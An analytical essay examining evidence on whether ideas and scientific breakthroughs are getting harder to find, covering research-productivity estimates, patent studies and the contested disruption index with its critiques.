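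Another economist, Martin Weitzman, was more optimistic about the supply of ideas in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). If people make new ideas by combining old ones, each new idea adds to the number of possible combinations. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500.

Suppose one in every hundred pairs of ideas produces a useful new idea. If people start with 100 ideas and try every new pair in each round, they have about 150 ideas after one round, 212 after two, 324 after three and 624 after four. Before long there are more pairs than anyone can test. If laboratories can test only 6,000 pairs a round, they get about 60 new ideas each time, while the number of untested pairs keeps growing. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth may be our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than the supply of possible ideas.

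In this example, each new idea takes about a hundred tests, no matter how many ideas came before it. That holds only if the success rate stays at one in a hundred. If people try the most promising pairs first, or if newer ideas are less useful as ingredients, each new idea takes more tests than the last. Even when a huge number of combinations remain untried, few of them may be any good.

Chemistry provides a partial test, because chemists know how many combinations of elements are possible. According to *The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s prompted the convergence to the periodic system*, chemists had reported about 13% of the possible two-element compounds by 1825 and about 23% by 1868, when they were working with 60 elements. Sixty elements make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, so chemists still had plenty of combinations to try. New elements made many more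 combinations possible in the mid-1840s, but discoveries didn't increase straight away. The number of new substances fell from 300 in 1842 to 163 in 1846, then later recovered.

The pattern is similar in medicine. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists connect only a small percentage of known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. That percentage has stayed fairly stable because the literature has kept pace with the growing number of combinations. The paper suggests that scientists may lack the resources or interest to make more connections, or that many combinations produce negative results. A lack of resources would support Weitzman, but if most of the remaining combinations fail, more resources wouldn't help much.

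### Measuring the ease of discovery

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, tried to measure directly whether discoveries become harder. He chose three fields with clear lists of discoveries and used size to estimate how easy each discovery was. Large mammals and large minor planets (mostly asteroids) should be easier to notice than small ones. Heavy elements should be harder to find than light ones because they tend to be rarer and less stable. He then fitted an exponential decline to the average ease of each year's discoveries.

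| Discoveries | Measure of ease | Yearly decline | Time to halve | Variation explained by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, 1802–2008 | Average diameter | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species, 1760–2003 | Average body weight | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements, 1669–2006 | Average of 1/atomic weight | 0.75% | 93 years | 35% |

The result for minor planets is convincing, but the other two are much noisier. Atomic weight is also a doubtful measure of how easy an element is to discover. Gold, mercury and lead are among the heaviest stable elements, yet people have known them since ancient times, so they fall outside Arbesman's data. Helium, the second lightest element, wasn't isolated on Earth until 1895. *Eurekometrics*, a later paper by Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis, calls size "a crude proxy" for difficulty.

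Even with a good measure of size, we wouldn't know how much work a discovery takes. While the average new minor planet was getting smaller, the total number discovered grew roughly exponentially. Smaller objects would have been harder to find with the telescopes of 1802, but later astronomers had better ones. Zoologists also kept describing about 250 new mammal species a decade, and chemists and physicists kept finding about four new elements a decade.

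Arbesman explained such totals by multiplying the falling ease of discovery by growing scientific output, and the resulting curve fitted the mammal data well. But he defined this product as the number of discoveries per unit of time and then fitted it to the cumulative total, so the good fit only weakly supports his explanation.

### Exhaustion or renewal?

*The description and number of undiscovered mammal species* separates some of the influences that Arbesman combined. In its model, the number of species described in a period is proportional to

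taxonomists × species still undescribed × efficiency

where efficiency means how good taxonomists are at finding new species. Suppose each taxonomist used to describe two species a year and now describes one. Perhaps half of the undescribed species are gone and efficiency is unchanged, or three-quarters are gone and efficiency has doubled. A third possibility is that almost none are gone and efficiency has halved, perhaps because taxonomists have more to learn or more paperwork to do. The model excludes this by assuming that efficiency never falls. With that assumption, any lasting fall in output per taxonomist has to come from exhaustion.

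Researchers would need independent evidence of efficiency to separate the causes. They could, for example, search the same forest with an old method and a new one. If the old method finds much less than it used to with the same effort and skill, the species it can detect are running out. If the new method finds plenty, better tools have renewed the supply, as Holton's model would predict. Researchers should also include the cost of developing and running the new method, because Rescher claims that renewal is possible but increasingly expensive.

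Counts of new species show that better methods can make up for the loss of easy discoveries for a very long time. *New Species in the Old World* examined more than 125,000 European animal species described since 1758. Europe has had more taxonomists for its size than anywhere else, yet taxonomists now describe over four times as many European species a year as they did two centuries ago. The paper attributes the increase to techniques for collecting species and telling them apart, which have improved faster than new species have become harder to find.

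Virus discovery has also sped up after technical advances. *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort* reports that discovery rose in the 1960s, when laboratories gained better ways to isolate and grow viruses, and again in the 2000s, with improved genetic sequencing. However, funding for virus surveillance in wildlife also grew after the SARS epidemic of 2002, so the second rise doesn't show that each discovery took less work.

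Discoveries can also stay numerous while each one adds less. *Tracking scientific discovery of avian phylogenetic diversity over 250 years* measured how much evolutionary history each new bird species added to the known family tree. A species with no close relatives adds much more than one closely related to a known species. Ornithologists had found nearly half of today's known evolutionary diversity by 1825, about 25 years before they had found half of the species. On average, the contribution of a new species fell by 0.77% a year, which halves it in about 90 years. Species discoveries have picked up slightly in recent decades, but the diversity they add has not, and the supply of undiscovered evolutionary history still appears nearly exhausted.

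These tests work best for things that people can list, such as birds or viruses. Nobody knows how many ideas physics or economics has left, and a new field may change what counts as a discovery. We could instead compare fields at the same age, measuring how much work the first important results took in fields that began around 1900, 1950 and 2000. We could also measure how often new fields appeared relative to the number of researchers. If new fields take no more work to start than old ones did and appear often enough, discoveries across research as a whole needn't take more work, even though they do within every field. If each generation of fields takes more work to start, Rescher is probably right.

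Weitzman's theory needs a different test, in which researchers try a random sample of neglected combinations and see how many work. Choosing the most promising ones would make the remaining supply look too good. If random combinations succeed as often as they did in the past, progress is limited by how many researchers can test. If they almost always fail, most of the useful ones may already be gone. A fall in output per researcher across the whole economy doesn't show which is true, because dwindling ideas, slower researchers or too few people moving into new fields could each cause it.

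## How many more researchers does the same rate of progress take?

If each discovery takes more work than the last, a field has to keep adding researchers just to maintain its pace. Growth economists work out how many with the equation

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

- A is the level of technology, usually measured by productivity, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets how much research achieves overall.
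- λ (lambda) shows how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.75, they produce only 68% more, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) shows how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means that they help, as better instruments do. A negative φ means that past discoveries have made the next ones harder.

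Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is exactly 1, A drops out of the right-hand side. A fixed number of researchers then produces the same percentage growth forever, and doubling their number permanently raises the growth rate. Paul Romer's influential 1990 model of growth makes this assumption. When φ is below 1, A^(1−φ) rises as technology improves, so the same researchers produce less and less growth. To keep growth constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ), which means that

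growth rate of L = (1 − φ)/λ × growth rate of A

The table shows what this implies for growth of 2% a year when λ is 1.

| φ | Amount each researcher adds per year as A rises | Yearly increase in researchers needed | Years until growth halves if the number of researchers is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises in proportion to A | None | Never |
| 0.5 | Rises more slowly than A | 1% | 100 |
| 0 | Stays the same | 2% | 50 |
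| −1 | Falls | 4% | 25 |

The last row matches the earlier example of draws from a Pareto distribution, where 2% growth also took 4% more draws each year. In the second row, old ideas make researchers more productive in absolute terms, but steady growth still takes more researchers every year. So needing more researchers doesn't by itself mean that ideas are running out.

### Counting researchers

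In 1995 the economist Charles Jones argued that φ must be below 1, because the number of American researchers had risen enormously but economic growth had not sped up. Defenders of Romer's assumption replied that a larger economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product may have stayed the same, with each product improving as fast as ever.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this reply on individual products. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. If that income is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $20 million a year has 200 effective researchers, even if much of the money pays for equipment. Less talented recruits earn less, so they count for less. They then divided the growth in output by the effective number of researchers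 to get research productivity.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 35% growth a year. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers, and found that the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The 2020 journal version gives the same figure. Since growth was steady, research productivity fell by the same factor. Counting the industry's research spending in other ways gives factors from 8 to 26.

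For crops, they used yields per acre, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For medicine, they counted newly approved drugs. They also estimated the years of life saved as fewer people died of a disease, using the number of scientific publications as a proxy for research effort.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
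| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold | 7 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | Fell 12-fold | 11 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold | – |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold | 10 |
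| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 13 |

Cotton is an exception, and cancer is a partial one. Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that figure had fallen to just over one.

To check whether these cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on American stock exchanges, measuring output by growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. On average, research productivity fell by about 9% a year, or 15-fold over three decades. This is probably their weakest evidence, because successful companies tend to grow more slowly as they mature, whatever their researchers discover.

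For the whole economy, output means growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two.

### Fourteen times the effort

If research productivity halves every 13 years, it halves 3.8 times in 50 years. Constant growth over that period takes 2^3.8, or about 14, times as much research effort, and over a century it takes about 200 times as much. Effort would have to grow by about 5.5% a year, but it grew by only 4.3% a year from the 1930s.

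The 13-year figure depends on how fast technology advances, because in the equation research productivity falls with technological progress, not with time itself. In chips, the most famous example of this decline, research productivity halved every ten years, faster than in the economy as a whole, but transistor counts doubled about five times in each of those decades. Bloom and colleagues therefore also estimated 1 − φ, which is about 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. To keep the same growth rate, the chip industry needs about 15% more researchers after transistor counts double, while the economy needs more than ten times as many after its productivity doubles.

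Allowing for duplicated work barely changes the estimate of the research effort needed over 50 years. With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 68%, but research productivity halves every 17 years instead of 13, which nearly offsets the loss.

### Is percentage growth the right target?

All of these estimates treat an idea as something that improves technology by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues admit that they chose this definition for convenience and that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. DeLong asked why exponential growth should be the benchmark in *Should-Read* (2017), a short note on the paper. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, in which case nobody should expect a fixed number of researchers to raise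 it by a constant percentage.

For chips, research productivity rises instead of falling if progress is measured by the number of transistors added rather than by percentage growth. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculated in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the number of transistors added to a chip per year was more than a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each one was adding about 64,000 times as many transistors. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, has defended percentages, arguing that a discovery typically shrinks every transistor by some proportion, however many the chip holds. That seems right, since a better manufacturing process improves the whole chip.

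The choice matters much less for the economy. Guzey and colleagues point out that American productivity rose roughly linearly from 1950 to 2014. But if the yearly gain stays the same while research effort rises 23-fold, each unit of effort adds only 1/23 as much, even in absolute terms. An estimate of 3.4 for 1 − φ puts φ at −2.4, far below zero, the value at which each researcher's absolute contribution would stay constant. Most of the crop results hold for the same reason. The objection is a good one against the chip results but mostly doesn't affect the others.

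Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues define an idea differently from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line, but they measured crop yields in percentages even though yields also rose in a straight line. If economists choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, the result depends only on how many researchers there were. This is a fair reason not to compare the size of the decline in medicine with that in farming. In medicine, however, using years made the decline look smaller than percentages would have, because two extra years is a smaller percentage of 75 than of 50.

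### What the measures miss

Falling productivity within each product would not matter much if people kept inventing new kinds of product, as in Holton's image of islands that turn out to be peninsulas. The estimate for the whole economy therefore matters a great deal, so Guzey and colleagues criticize the measure it uses, total factor productivity. In the United States, this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, even though the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. It also largely misses free products. Sales of the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* counted towards national output, while Wikipedia, which far more people use, adds almost nothing.

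So the measure is clearly poor over a single decade, and it may well understate recent progress. But the error would have to be enormous to reverse the result. If growth in the 2000s was twice the official rate and the figure for the 1930s was correct, research productivity still fell about twentyfold. Bloom and colleagues concede that the few researchers who create new products could be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers went into improving existing ones. They think this unlikely, because a growing population should supply more of both kinds of researcher.

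Guzey and colleagues also used four assumptions to turn the 18-fold rise in chip researchers into a fall by half. Leaving out research on other subjects reduces the rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. If half of the remaining work was for other semiconductor products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold. A 4-fold drop in researchers' average talent would cancel the remaining rise. If ageing firms had also made their staff half as effective, the number needed would have halved. Guzey and colleagues don't believe the final figure, but offer it to show how fragile the estimate is.

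The last two steps are weaker than the others. Measuring researchers by what they cost already partly accounts for talent. And if bureaucracy slows researchers down, a firm needs more of them even if ideas are not scarce. Bloom and colleagues mention similar possibilities, such as firms spending more on research that protects their market position.

### More patents, but not more growth

Testing whether ideas are the problem requires counting them separately from growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) does this by linking patents to census records of American private companies from 1977 onwards. It then examines how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

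In the first step, they found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% got about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and 4.6% more at the end. Patents per dollar did fall among companies listed on the stock market, which helps explain why earlier studies reached more pessimistic conclusions. But those companies' share of patents had dropped from 63% to 55%.

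The second step, from patents to growth in sales per worker, did not weaken either. In the five years from 1977, a firm whose stock of patents grew by an extra 10 percentage points had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth left over after accounting for patents and for each firm's size and age rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about where it had started.

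These results conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Suppose ten researchers find two ideas each in a year and add them to a stock of 1,000, which grows by 2%. Later, twenty researchers find three ideas each in a year, but the stock is now 4,000, so it grows by only 1.5%. Each researcher now finds 50% more ideas, but growth per researcher has fallen by more than 60%. The equation predicts this when φ is between 0 and 1.

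The same gap appears in the estimates by Fort and colleagues. Research spending nearly tripled over their period, but the sales growth they could attribute to patents fell from 4 percentage points in 1982–1987 to 2 points in 2012–2017. They offer several explanations. More patents a year don't guarantee that a firm's stock of patents grows faster, the timing of innovations is partly luck, and the data leave out sales by American firms' foreign operations.

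Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests three possible reasons why growth slowed across firms in general: ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth has meant fewer start-ups, and established companies use political connections to hold off competitors. The first is still partly a problem with ideas, because an invention that helps its owner as much as ever but helps other firms less is worth less to the economy.

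Competition could have a similar effect. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but so did technological rivalry, and research became obsolete faster. When a firm's research makes a competitor's product obsolete, the firm can gain much more than it adds to total output.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. They leave out trade secrets, and one patent can be worth thousands of others. Changes in the law or in company strategy can also raise the number of patents without any change in what people invent. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with citations from other firms and with the top 5% of patents on the text-based score that Kelly and colleagues developed. Both measures ended the period higher per research dollar than they began, although the second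 surged and then fell back. They also argue that if patents had become more trivial, their link with growth should have weakened. That is reassuring, but growing firms may file more patents, so the link doesn't show that the patents caused the growth. Patents are decent evidence that companies haven't become worse at producing inventions, but much weaker evidence about ideas that nobody can patent, including most basic science.

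### Are markets the obstacle?

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* goes further and argues that markets are at fault. Crop yields would stagnate, for example, if researchers bred better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them. The essay's main argument is about which firms expand. Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers, and one produces 100 units per worker while the other produces 50, for an average of 75. Good ideas then raise output per worker by 10% at both firms, but the better firm's share of the workforce falls to 40%. The industry's average rises only to 77, a gain of less than 3%.

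The essay cites research that found this kind of shift in the United States, with less productive firms gaining market share. It also cites work that attributes the loss of economic dynamism mainly to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders. It gives no definite explanation for why markets have stopped rewarding the better firms.

Weak competition could explain some of the disappointing growth of recent decades, but its timing doesn't fit the longer decline. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell 41-fold, and only a factor of 1.7 of that came between the 1980s and the 2000s. The remaining factor of about 24 came earlier, mostly before the data of Fort and colleagues begin and before the loss of dynamism that the essay describes. And if farmers were ignoring better seeds, yields should have risen faster on trial plots than on farms, which somebody could check.

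### Is the pattern too regular to be a coincidence?

In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing effort by default, because the same pattern appears in so many unrelated fields. He also found it absurd to expect progress to grow in proportion to the number of researchers. If it had done so since 1930, the economy would now be growing by about 50% a year. By his rough estimate, ancient Greece had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, and it's hard to believe that we make a thousand times as many great discoveries. Shakespeare's England had 1% of the population of today's English-speaking world, which doesn't seem to have a hundred writers of his stature.

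These comparisons are good evidence that φ is below 1. In the equation, any φ below 1 produces steady growth as long as the number of researchers grows steadily, so we don't need a deeper law to explain them. The causation may sometimes run the other way, since chip companies treated the doubling of transistor counts as a target and presumably hired as many people as it took to meet it. Progress also isn't always so regular. American life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years a decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years a decade after 1950.

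Alexander considered three explanations for falling output per researcher. One is that only a few exceptional people make progress, and expanding a field just adds mediocre ones. He rejected it because a larger population should also contain more geniuses. But the American population has grown only about 2.5-fold since 1930, while research effort has grown more than 20-fold. If the number of exceptional researchers had only kept pace with population, diluted talent could account for most of the fall. The number probably grew faster than that, since far more people now get the education to become scientists, but Alexander's argument still doesn't rule this explanation out.

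Another explanation is that universities have become worse places to do research, with longer apprenticeships and more time spent on grant applications. He objected that this can't explain a pattern that also appears in art and sport and goes back to ancient Athens. The company data support him, because research productivity also fell at chip makers, which don't depend on academic grants.

Alexander favoured the remaining explanation, that the easy findings have been used up. In 1669 an alchemist discovered phosphorus in urine, while element 117 took an international team with a reactor and particle accelerators. But some of his examples fit a different explanation better. The number of annual marathons has grown from two to more than 800 since 1900, yet records have fallen no faster. Each record is harder to beat than the last, as in the lottery of independent draws, even though runners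 haven't used anything up. The same explanation may apply to Shakespeare.

The post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that if the exhaustion of easy discoveries were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all of those discoveries still ahead of them. Instead, progress has sped up over the long run. The equation is consistent with this, because growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises as well as on φ, and for most of history that number hardly rose.

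Someone at the conference where Alexander made his case objected that the number of researchers can't grow exponentially forever. He replied that people who bet against long-running trends have a poor record. According to the equation, with the estimates for the American economy and initial growth of 1.5% a year, freezing the number of researchers would halve the growth rate in about 20 years and cut it to a quarter in about 60.

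## Are breakthroughs becoming rarer?

Growth statistics add up gains of every size, so they can't show whether breakthroughs are becoming rarer. The most disputed attempt to measure this uses the disruption index, or CD index (for "consolidating" and "disruptive"). Under this index, a paper counts as having made earlier work obsolete if later authors cite it without also citing its sources.

To score a paper, researchers find every later paper, usually from the next five years, that cites either the paper itself or anything in its reference list. They count three groups:

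- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper.

The score is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score ranges from −1, when every later paper in the count cites both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when none cites the references. For example, if five later papers cite only the paper, two cite it together with a reference, and three cite only the references, the score is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3.

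Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate how electrons behave in materials, scores −0.22, although it also contributed to a Nobel prize. Important papers can therefore have low scores, even when their results are surprising. David Baltimore's 1970 paper surprised many biologists by showing that some viruses copy RNA into DNA, yet it scores −0.55.

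The score also depends on how complete the citation records are and how much people cite. The table shows how the example paper's score changes when only these two factors vary.

| Change | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| The database lacks one of the two references | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| The database lacks both references | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ten more papers cite the references | 5 | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |

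### A steep decline

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from six datasets. In their main results for papers, the average score fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For patents, it fell between 1980 and 2010 from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. The steepest falls came early in each period.

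Park and colleagues doubted that the decline came from running out of easy findings, because different fields would probably run out at different times. They partly blamed narrower reading, since authors increasingly cited older work, their own work and a less varied range of sources. But we would also expect a similar fall in every field if the citation records had changed. According to the *Peer Review File*, one of the paper's referees was also unsure whether scores from different decades could be compared at all.

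Even in these data, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed. If 1,000 of the 100,000 papers published in a year are highly disruptive, their share is 1%. If output grows to a million papers and 1,000 are still highly disruptive, their share falls to 0.1%. The average falls because there are so many more of the other papers, even though the number of breakthroughs is the same.

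### Papers with no recorded references

The paper in the third row of the table scores 1 because the database has no references for it. No later paper can then count as citing its references, so B and R are both zero, and a single later citation is enough for the maximum score.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that such records caused most of the decline. The 2023 study's averages included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1, but a bug in plotting software omitted them from its charts of how scores were distributed. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers and patents, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

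They then looked up the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. The share of records without listed references had fallen over time, which they attributed to better record-keeping.

Papers with no recorded references can greatly raise the average disruption score. Suppose that 30% of one year's papers have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest average 0.02. The overall average is 0.31. If only 3% of papers lack recorded references in a later year, the average falls to 0.05, even though the other papers are exactly as disruptive as before.

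*Nature*, which had published the original study, took almost three years to publish the critique, according to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works. The critique appeared on 12 August 2026 under a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, alongside a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). VUB said that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said that the decline remains large even when his team uses the critics' data and methods.

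In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, an earlier version of the reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) point out that the critics relied partly on SciSciNet, a free database. About 20% of the items there that could be classified weren't research, including millions of editorials, obituaries and letters, 456 *For Dummies* guides, and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Such items rarely cite anything, and their share fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could produce the same trend as improving records. The original study had used Web of Science, a commercial database, and excluded non-research items. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had references for 45 of them. The original study had left out the other three.

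So the 93% figure is poor evidence about the original data. But Holst and colleagues also removed the papers scoring 1 from Web of Science data, and the decline nearly disappeared there too. The Economist reports that the two sides still disagree about whether the critics reconstructed those data properly.

In their reply, Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical model, which treats papers with no references as a separate group, to their original data. The average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is less than a quarter of the fall the 2023 study reported in either the social sciences (0.48) or the physical sciences (0.36). The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists. For patents, the remaining fall is 0.155, about half of what the study first reported.

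Park and colleagues stress that these declines are statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers almost any difference would be. They also say that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131. This comparison makes the decline sound large, but the reason could equally be that the index barely separates great papers from average ones. Scores are so close together that an extra 0.082 would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile.

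Park and colleagues reasonably argue against excluding every paper without references. Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, for example, cited nothing and founded a field. But it makes little sense to give every such paper the maximum score as soon as it receives one citation. The original study probably found a real change in citation patterns, but most of the steep drop for papers came from how the index scores works without references.

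### Longer reference lists and missing patents

Even with perfect records, the index would tend to fall as authors cite more. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, start by rewriting the formula as

CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

A later paper can cite the original only once, so F + B grows roughly in line with the number of papers. R grows with both the number of papers and the length of their reference lists, because a longer list is more likely to include one of the original's sources. The ratio R/(F + B) therefore rises as lists get longer, which pushes the score towards zero.

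Reference lists have grown by about 1.8% a year, which makes them 3.2 times as long after 65 years. In *Nature*, the average article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. A paper for which (F − B)/(F + B) is 0.5 and R/(F + B) is 1 scores 0.5/2, or 0.25. If R/(F + B) grows in proportion to reference lists, a paper that displaces its sources equally well 65 years later scores 0.5/4.2, or 0.12.

After allowing for this in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005, but the rise was so small that they call it noise. Their sample begins after the steepest reported decline, though, and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (Bentley, Borycz and colleagues, 2023) covered a longer period by applying a weighted version of the index to the papers from the earlier 2023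 study. The average stayed close to neutral for fifty years and rose modestly after 2000.

In their reply, Park and colleagues left R out of the formula and still found a decline, whereas scores stayed flat when they shuffled the citations at random. Petersen and colleagues argue that longer reference lists also lower scores calculated without R. This is plausible because an author with room for fifty references is more likely to cite both a new paper and the older work behind it, which raises B.

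Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) found another gap in the patent data in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* The original study ignored all citations to patents granted before 1976. It therefore recorded a 1980 patent with 13 citations, all to patents from between 1958 and 1974, as citing none, but kept all 11 citations in a 2003 patent. When Macher and colleagues restored the missing citations, the average score in 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, while the 2010 average stayed at 0.05. The decline between those years shrank from 0.34 to 0.04, so the missing citations explain 88% of the original decline.

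This also weakens the reply's estimate for patents. The critics' model adjusts for patents with no recorded references, but not for those that lost only some of them, like the paper in the second row of the table. The remaining fall of 0.155 is therefore probably still too large.

### Disruption that lasts

A paper can displace earlier work and then soon be displaced itself. Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science*, proposed scoring these two effects separately. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) explains that the method scores each citation link instead of each paper. One average measures how far a paper displaces the works it cites, and another measures how far later papers displace it. A persistently disruptive paper scores high on the first and low on the second. Such papers are more likely than others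 to win awards, including Nobel prizes.

Deng and colleagues found that recent papers are less disruptive overall, but that those that do displace earlier work are more likely to last. In *Studies making lasting paradigm shifts are on the rise*, Brainard (2025) called the rising share of persistently disruptive papers a "bright spot".

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Park, Leahey and Funk, give a gloomier reading in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* They point out that the rise comes from a collapse in the second average. Papers last longer because less new work displaces them, not because they displace more themselves. Longer reference lists may also be partly responsible. If authors cite old and new work together more often, every paper looks less disruptive and also less likely to be disrupted. The finding is good evidence that the index mixes up two different things, but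 not that breakthroughs are becoming more common.

### Evidence without citations

Wu and colleagues collected 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. Many of the studies use the same few citation databases and could share their faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The studies that don't use citations are more useful. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others report that disruptiveness has declined in Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints, and that firms displace one another less often.

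Studies that don't use citations can still have similar problems. Two of the studies compare the features of cars and mobile phones, and both find that early models were the most disruptive. The car data begin in 2014, so the earliest models in the data have no recorded predecessors, much like the patents whose references were missing from the database. The inventory also includes exceptions, such as fetal surgery, where disruptiveness has risen.

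The words in papers are another source of evidence. Park and colleagues divided the number of different words in each year's titles by the total number of words, and found that this ratio fell by between 76% and 88% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. Verbs such as "produce" and "measure" also gave way to ones such as "improve" and "enhance". But the ratio tends to fall as the number of titles grows, because more of the words are repeats.

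Staša Milojević, who studies how science develops, avoided this by taking samples of equal size. According to Clancy's *Science is getting harder*, she counted the different topics in random sets of 10,000 topic phrases from titles. The number generally rose during the twentieth century, levelled off sometime after the 1970s and has recently fallen slightly. This suggests that science has stopped broadening, a much milder result than a fall of more than three-quarters since 1945.

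### Asking scientists about Nobel prizes

Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, tried a more direct method in 2018 by asking scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. A physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect, in which X-rays lose energy when they scatter off electrons, and giant magnetoresistance, which made it possible to read much denser hard disks. Each decade's score was the chance that respondents would prefer a random discovery from that decade to one from another decade. Nanopolitan (2018) reports that 93 physicists judged 1,370 pairs of physics discoveries covering nine decades.

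The physicists gave their highest ratings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developing, and lower ratings to later decades. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century rated higher than the first, with no clear trend after 1950. The survey stopped at the 1980s because too few later discoveries had won prizes, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018).

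Older discoveries benefit from hindsight, and physicists learn quantum mechanics as students and use it throughout their careers. Some of the decline in physics may therefore just reflect the age of the discoveries. But chemists and biologists also had hindsight and didn't prefer the oldest work, so hindsight probably can't explain the whole result for physics.

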